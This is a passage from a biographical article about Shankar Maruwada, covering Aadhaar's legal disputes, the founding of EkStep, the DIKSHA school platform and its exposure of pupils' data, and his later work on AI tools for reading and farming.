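Defenders of Aadhaar answer that life without papers was already a form of exclusion. In Governance Now's *The UID pioneer thinks Aadhaar controversies miss the point*, a UIDAI insider describes a woman who could not cash a Rs 25,000 cheque because she had no bank account and no document to open one with. Business-school professors Arun Sundararajan and Ravi Bapna found early on, in *India's Unique Identity (UID) Reaching Underprivileged Households That Have No Existing ID*, that enrolment was reaching poor households with no identity document. This is good evidence that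 many people benefited from having the number, but it is a weaker defence of making it compulsory, since the woman with the cheque would have gained just as much from a voluntary one.

On privacy, Nilekani's standard reply was that UIDAI held only basic details and that any further data stayed with the bank or other service that collected it. "This is not big brother," he told Merchant, in *One in a billion*. Merchant adds that the issue meant more to activists in the big cities than to the rural poor. *The Poverty of Privacy* (Srinivasan, Bailur and colleagues, 2018) suggests otherwise. It draws on interviews with low-income people at six sites in three states, who had privacy concerns but weighed them against their need for the state to recognise them.

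The Supreme Court upheld the Aadhaar Act in September 2018 by four judges to one, more than six years after Maruwada had left. The majority allowed the government to require the number for welfare benefits and income tax. It struck down the rules that forced people to link the number to bank accounts and mobile phones, and barred schools from demanding it for admission. The court also cut how long UIDAI could keep logs of identity checks from five years to six months. In 2010, the trade press had reported that Aadhaar kept no record of transactions. The dissenting judge would have struck down the whole law. Parliament amended the act in 2019 to let people use Aadhaar voluntarily for phones and bank accounts, but according to the Digital Empowerment Foundation's *Perception Survey on Aadhaar Based Service Delivery* (2023), the ruling and the amendment affected schools, banks and phone companies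 differently.

Aadhaar's merits are still disputed. The computer scientist Banerjee (2026) argues in *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look* that the evidence for the system's accuracy and savings is weaker than its international reputation suggests. On 30 October 2026 a government minister, Rajiv Ranjan Singh, said that Aadhaar would no longer be the basis for government schemes, and proposed voter cards and biometrics instead. His remark may change little, because his ministry pays no money directly to individuals (Business Today, *'Aadhaar card will no longer be the basis'*, 2026). Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026) warns that the switch could exclude a new group of people, because a recent revision removed about 130 million names from the voter rolls.

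## EkStep: founding, school platforms and present roles

Maruwada left UIDAI three years before EkStep was founded. He invests in start-ups and mentors their founders, and probably did some of this during those years. The University of California San Diego biography describes him as an investor and mentor, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East calls him an active angel investor, but neither names a company he backed or gives dates for his investments.

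Nandan Nilekani stood for Parliament in Bangalore South in 2014 as a Congress candidate, and Maruwada managed the entire campaign, according to Madhuchandra R, a colleague whom Jha interviewed. The two men had met in 2009 at a dinner connected with India's first TED conference, when Maruwada considered himself retired. After Nilekani lost, several campaign staff who had also worked on Aadhaar stayed together to look for another project. Much of EkStep's first team came from the campaign, though Cypher goes straight from Aadhaar to EkStep without mentioning it.

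### Founding and money

Rohini Nilekani had the original idea for EkStep. In 2014 she and her husband, Nandan, visited edX, a Harvard and MIT venture that offers university courses online, and she wondered whether something similar could help Indian children learn to read and do arithmetic. She had worked in primary education for many years. According to Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies, she chaired Pratham Books, a non-profit children's publisher, from 2004 to 2014 and was its main funder. In an August 2015 interview for Business Standard's *Lunch with BS*, Nandan Nilekani said that he was "basically unemployed" after the election, and the couple discussed surveys in which about half the children in class 5 could not do class 2 sums.

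Nandan Nilekani became EkStep's chairperson, Rohini Nilekani a director and Maruwada the chief executive. Maruwada also found the name. He told Jha that he had seen the word *ek*, Hindi for "one", on a torn poster beside a homeless child studying under a flyover. The founders registered the organisation in February 2015. TBCY's *Shankar Maruwada, Co-Founder and CEO, EkStep Foundation*, a set of podcast notes, gives 2014 as the founding year, which is when the group began to meet.

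EkStep aimed to improve learning opportunities for 200 million children by 2020. Pramod Varma, who had designed Aadhaar's technology and became EkStep's chief technology officer, told Jha that the team knew "nothing about education", so it spent much of the first year questioning roughly 100 people who knew the field. The team stayed at 25 to 30 people and hired small outside firms to write the software.

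Business Standard reported in 2015 that the Nilekanis had donated $10 million to get EkStep going, while Jha writes that they set aside $10 million a year. Apnaguide had to save cash after three months, but the Nilekanis did not press EkStep for quick results, so Maruwada could drop products that were still growing.

In 2015 EkStep tried to build a "super app" that other education apps could connect to, and staff took reading and arithmetic tests to small private schools. They celebrated when 1,000 children had taken part. EkStep's next product was Genie, a learning app for phones, which reached about 10,000 children in 2016, against a goal of 200 million. Maruwada later called the choice to abandon Genie "one of the most courageous decisions we took".

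### The code in the textbook

EkStep's field visits suggested that parents regarded lessons on a phone as a side dish, like pickle, and school as the main meal. Using Genie had meant taking up something new, so Maruwada looked for something families already used and settled on the printed textbook. In Founding Fuel's *The ant and the elephant*, he says that India prints a billion textbooks every year. The new plan was to print QR codes in them, each linked to digital lessons on the topic of that page.

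Suppose a publisher adds a code beside the heading of the fractions chapter in a class 6 textbook it is already printing. The teacher, who prepares from that chapter anyway, can scan the code to find a video or extra exercises for class. A pupil stuck on the homework can scan the same code at home to go through the explanation again. The syllabus and timetable don't change, and nobody has to search the internet for a lesson that fits.

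Maruwada calls this "plus one" thinking. Each person should have to add only one small step to an existing habit, but together these steps should make a large difference to the system. He contrasts this with the usual approach of finding something that works for a few hundred people and then trying to expand it. He says that twenty thousand ants do not make an elephant, so anyone who wants an elephant has to design one. For EkStep, that meant asking from the start what could work for 200 million children, even if it helped each child less than a tutor or a carefully run local programme would.

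The steps were less equal than the phrase implies. Printing a code is easy, but somebody had to make lessons in many languages and match them to each topic. The pupil's step also required a phone and an internet connection, which poor families often lacked. According to Jha, more than 600 million printed textbooks carried the codes by 2023, but that figure doesn't show how many of the codes people scanned.

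### Who built and ran DIKSHA

In late 2016 or early 2017 EkStep began work on Sunbird, a platform to support the codes. It built Sunbird in separate parts so that a government or charity could replace any it disliked. The education ministry used Sunbird as the base for DIKSHA, the national school platform it launched on Teachers' Day in September 2017. From 2018 EkStep put nearly all its effort into Sunbird and DIKSHA.

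The ministry owned DIKSHA and set its policies. National education bodies and the states used it to train teachers, more than 10 million by Jha's count. By 2023, 35 states and territories had adopted it. EkStep's contribution is harder to define, partly because its own people have described it differently. Maruwada told Jha that EkStep went to "great depths to help the government build Diksha". In StratNewsGlobal's *From Aadhaar to AI*, a 2026 interview, the EkStep director David Menezes said the foundation built the platform and handed it over to the government in 2021.

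EkStep also monitored DIKSHA's servers. Madhuchandra described television screens on the fourth floor of EkStep's office that showed the platform's load, which peaked at 25,000 transactions a second during the pandemic. At least in the early years, then, EkStep did much more than publish free code for the ministry to use.

### Two hundred million children

Use of DIKSHA was in the hundreds of thousands around 2018 and rose enormously when schools closed in 2020. Jha reports 60 billion minutes of learning that year. In early 2023, the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, put enrolments at 166,211,232, according to The Leaflet's *Serious allegations emerge against Diksha app for breach of personal data*. That August, Oracle (2023), which had just won the contract to host DIKSHA, announced that the platform served 200 million students.

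EkStep considers the goal achieved, and Jha's 2023 history has "Impacting 200 Million Children" on its cover, but the history does not give the date when the total passed 200 million. More than two years after the deadline, the enrolment count was 166 million, which suggests that EkStep missed it. The count is a rough guide, since one person may enrol several times and a pupil who only scans a code may not enrol. EkStep probably did make digital lessons available to about 200 million children, though later than planned and partly because the pandemic left many of them no other schooling.

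Reach of this kind is weak evidence of learning. If 200 million children had shared the 60 billion minutes equally, each would have had five hours for the year, and teachers used some of those minutes. Deepika Mogilishetty, EkStep's policy chief, told Jha that the core problem of basic reading and arithmetic "has not been solved yet after five years". Maruwada has since moved the target and now wants India to have largely solved the problem by 2030.

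Better evidence would come from comparing children who used the platform with similar children who did not. Researchers did this for another organisation's software in 80 schools in Rajasthan between 2017 and 2020. J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India* reports that after 18 months, pupils in schools with the software scored higher in mathematics and Hindi than pupils in the comparison schools. The software adjusted lessons to each child, much as EkStep had first hoped to do, and schools used it during the normal school day. EkStep's history includes no comparable result for Genie, the QR codes or DIKSHA.

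### Pupils' data

Human Rights Watch (2022) examined eight education products that the Indian government had authorised during the pandemic, including DIKSHA. It found that DIKSHA could collect a child's precise location and the time it was recorded, and that the app sent children's personal data to Google for advertising. Some states had set quotas for teachers to get pupils to download it. Human Rights Watch argued that children could not meaningfully consent, because refusing meant giving up their lessons.

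A more direct failure came to light in January 2023, when WIRED's *Flaw in Diksha App Exposed the Data of Millions of Indian Students* reported that an unprotected server had left users' records open to anyone online. Human Rights Watch's *Indian Government App Exposed Children's Personal Data* (2023) reports that the records of nearly 600,000 students and more than a million teachers were exposed for more than a year. The students' records included names, schools, test scores and partly hidden phone numbers. Varma says in Jha's history that he had been very clear that "we will not collect any personal information about anybody", but Diksha, which EkStep had helped to build, did collect it.

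The ministry denied that DIKSHA collected precise locations or used data for advertising, and acknowledged recording only the user's state and district. It did not explain why the app contained an advertising tracker. In February it announced an outside security audit. Human Rights Watch's *Indian Government Moves to Remedy Its Violation of Children’s Privacy* (2023) reports that Amarendra Behera, joint director of the agency in charge of DIKSHA, said he had also asked EkStep to secure the stored data, and described the foundation as "managing the technical operations" of the app. EkStep denied operating DIKSHA. It said that it had supported the app for years, but that the ministry was responsible for security and data policy.

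Menezes dated the handover to 2021, which fits EkStep's denial, but Behera was still assigning technical responsibility to EkStep in 2023. The open server went offline soon after WIRED sent Mogilishetty links to it, so EkStep could either close the server or quickly reach someone who could. The ministry had the legal duty to protect its pupils, but EkStep was close enough to the system to share the blame for the open server.

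### Present roles

Maruwada is still chief executive of EkStep, according to the World Bank's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a programme of events in Delhi that February. The fullest source for his other posts is a profile in Early Childhood Matters, which is undated but describes EkStep's recent programmes. He is co-chair of the Centre for Open Societal Systems at the International Institute of Information Technology Bangalore and a board member of the Centre for Exponential Change. He also sits on the advisory boards of India Leadership for Social Sector and the Udhyam Learning Foundation.

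He serves on an expert council at NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, that advises on digital public infrastructure up to 2047, the centenary of independence. Earlier he served on the steering committee for the national school curriculum and on committees for DIKSHA, for the government's wider plan for digital education, and for its online training platform, iGOT. These appointments gave officials access to someone who had built large systems, but they also had the head of EkStep advising the government on a platform that ran on EkStep's software.

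### Early childhood and reading aloud

Bachpan Manao ("celebrate childhood") promotes play and early learning for children up to the age of eight. EkStep coordinates the network behind it, which had more than 75 organisations at its launch, according to The CSR Journal, and later more than 100. In February 2025 it started a television campaign with the broadcaster NDTV, whose coverage showed families joining in children's games at local festivals (NDTV, 2025). Maruwada said the intent was "to create a joyful narrative" about the early years (Indian Television, *Bachpan Manao*). The campaign resembles his work at UIDAI, where many local organisations also carried a national message. It has official support too. Maruwada and the government's school education secretary wrote an Indian Express article on the value of play that ends with the campaign's slogan (Kumar and Maruwada, 2024).

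With AXL, short for Assisted Language and Math Learning, EkStep returned to the personalised lessons it had given up with Genie. A child reads a passage aloud to a computer, which picks out mispronounced words and makes the next passage easier or harder. The program can run offline. EkStep's *EdTech for Equitable Education* (2025) describes it as a tool for grades 1 to 8 in schools' existing computer labs, so this time the child needs no phone and practises during the school day. EkStep developed AXL with AI4Bharat, a group at IIT Madras that builds speech and translation models for Indian languages. Nilekani first funded the group through EkStep in 2022, according to Inc42's *Nandan Nilekani Commits Second Grant To AI4Bharat*.

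Karnataka tried AI lessons with EkStep in three schools in 2024–25 and then decided to extend them to 1,145. Deccan Herald's *Education dept in Karnataka extends AI-powered initiative to over 1K schools* quotes a claim of "noticeable improvement" in reading at the pilot schools, but three schools are little evidence for such a large expansion. EkStep's *Let's Help Every Child Read and Do Math* puts AXL at close to 16,000 schools in 11 states, but this total includes places where it is "active, piloting, or in discussion", so the number using it must be smaller. One obstacle is a shortage of headphones in school computer labs, which EkStep and other organisations discussed at a meeting with the education ministry.

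### What he wants from AI

Maruwada wants AI to become so ordinary that people stop noticing it. On 20 February 2026 he chaired a panel in Delhi, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Building Population-Scale Digital Public Infrastructure for AI* (2026). He asked the audience who used UPI, India's instant-payment system, and then who knew how it worked, and the hands went down. Technology that serves a whole population "has to be boring", he said. He expects people to think of AI one day as they now think of spectacles, which seemed magical 500 years ago. He argued that the United States gained more than Germany from the second industrial revolution because it spread inventions through its economy, even though Germany was ahead in chemistry. He wants organisations to share what they learn about AI, so that the next user faces less cost and risk, and the benefits to reach all of society. He hopes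 that by 2030 DPI, which now stands for digital public infrastructure, will stand for "digital public intelligence".

Payments are an easier case than advice because a shopkeeper knows within seconds whether the money has arrived, while a farmer may not discover for weeks that an AI program recommended the wrong dose of pesticide. Trevor Mundel of the Gates Foundation said on the same panel that health systems, at least, must let people examine the reasons for a recommendation.

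EkStep's *100 AI Diffusion Pathways by 2030* (2026) describes its plan for sharing experience. A "pathway" is a written guide to one working AI project, along with the project's reusable parts, such as software, safety tests and a list of known failures. EkStep's partners include Anthropic, Google's foundation, the Gates Foundation, the United Nations Development Programme and the governments of Ethiopia, Italy and Kenya.

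The main example is MahaVISTAAR, an AI service that gives farmers in Maharashtra information about crops, weather and prices, which took nine months to build. Ethiopia then built a comparable service in three months, and the Indian dairy co-operative Amul launched one in three weeks. EkStep attributes the shorter times to shared knowledge. Menezes told StratNewsGlobal that Amul's data was already well organised, which also partly explains its speed.

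EkStep says more than 3 million of Maharashtra's 16 million farmers use MahaVISTAAR. A month earlier, Nilekani had cited 2.5 million downloads, but many people download an app without using it much. According to Menezes, use picked up only after the developers added a helpline that worked on basic phones, and daily queries then rose from a few hundred to about 10,000.
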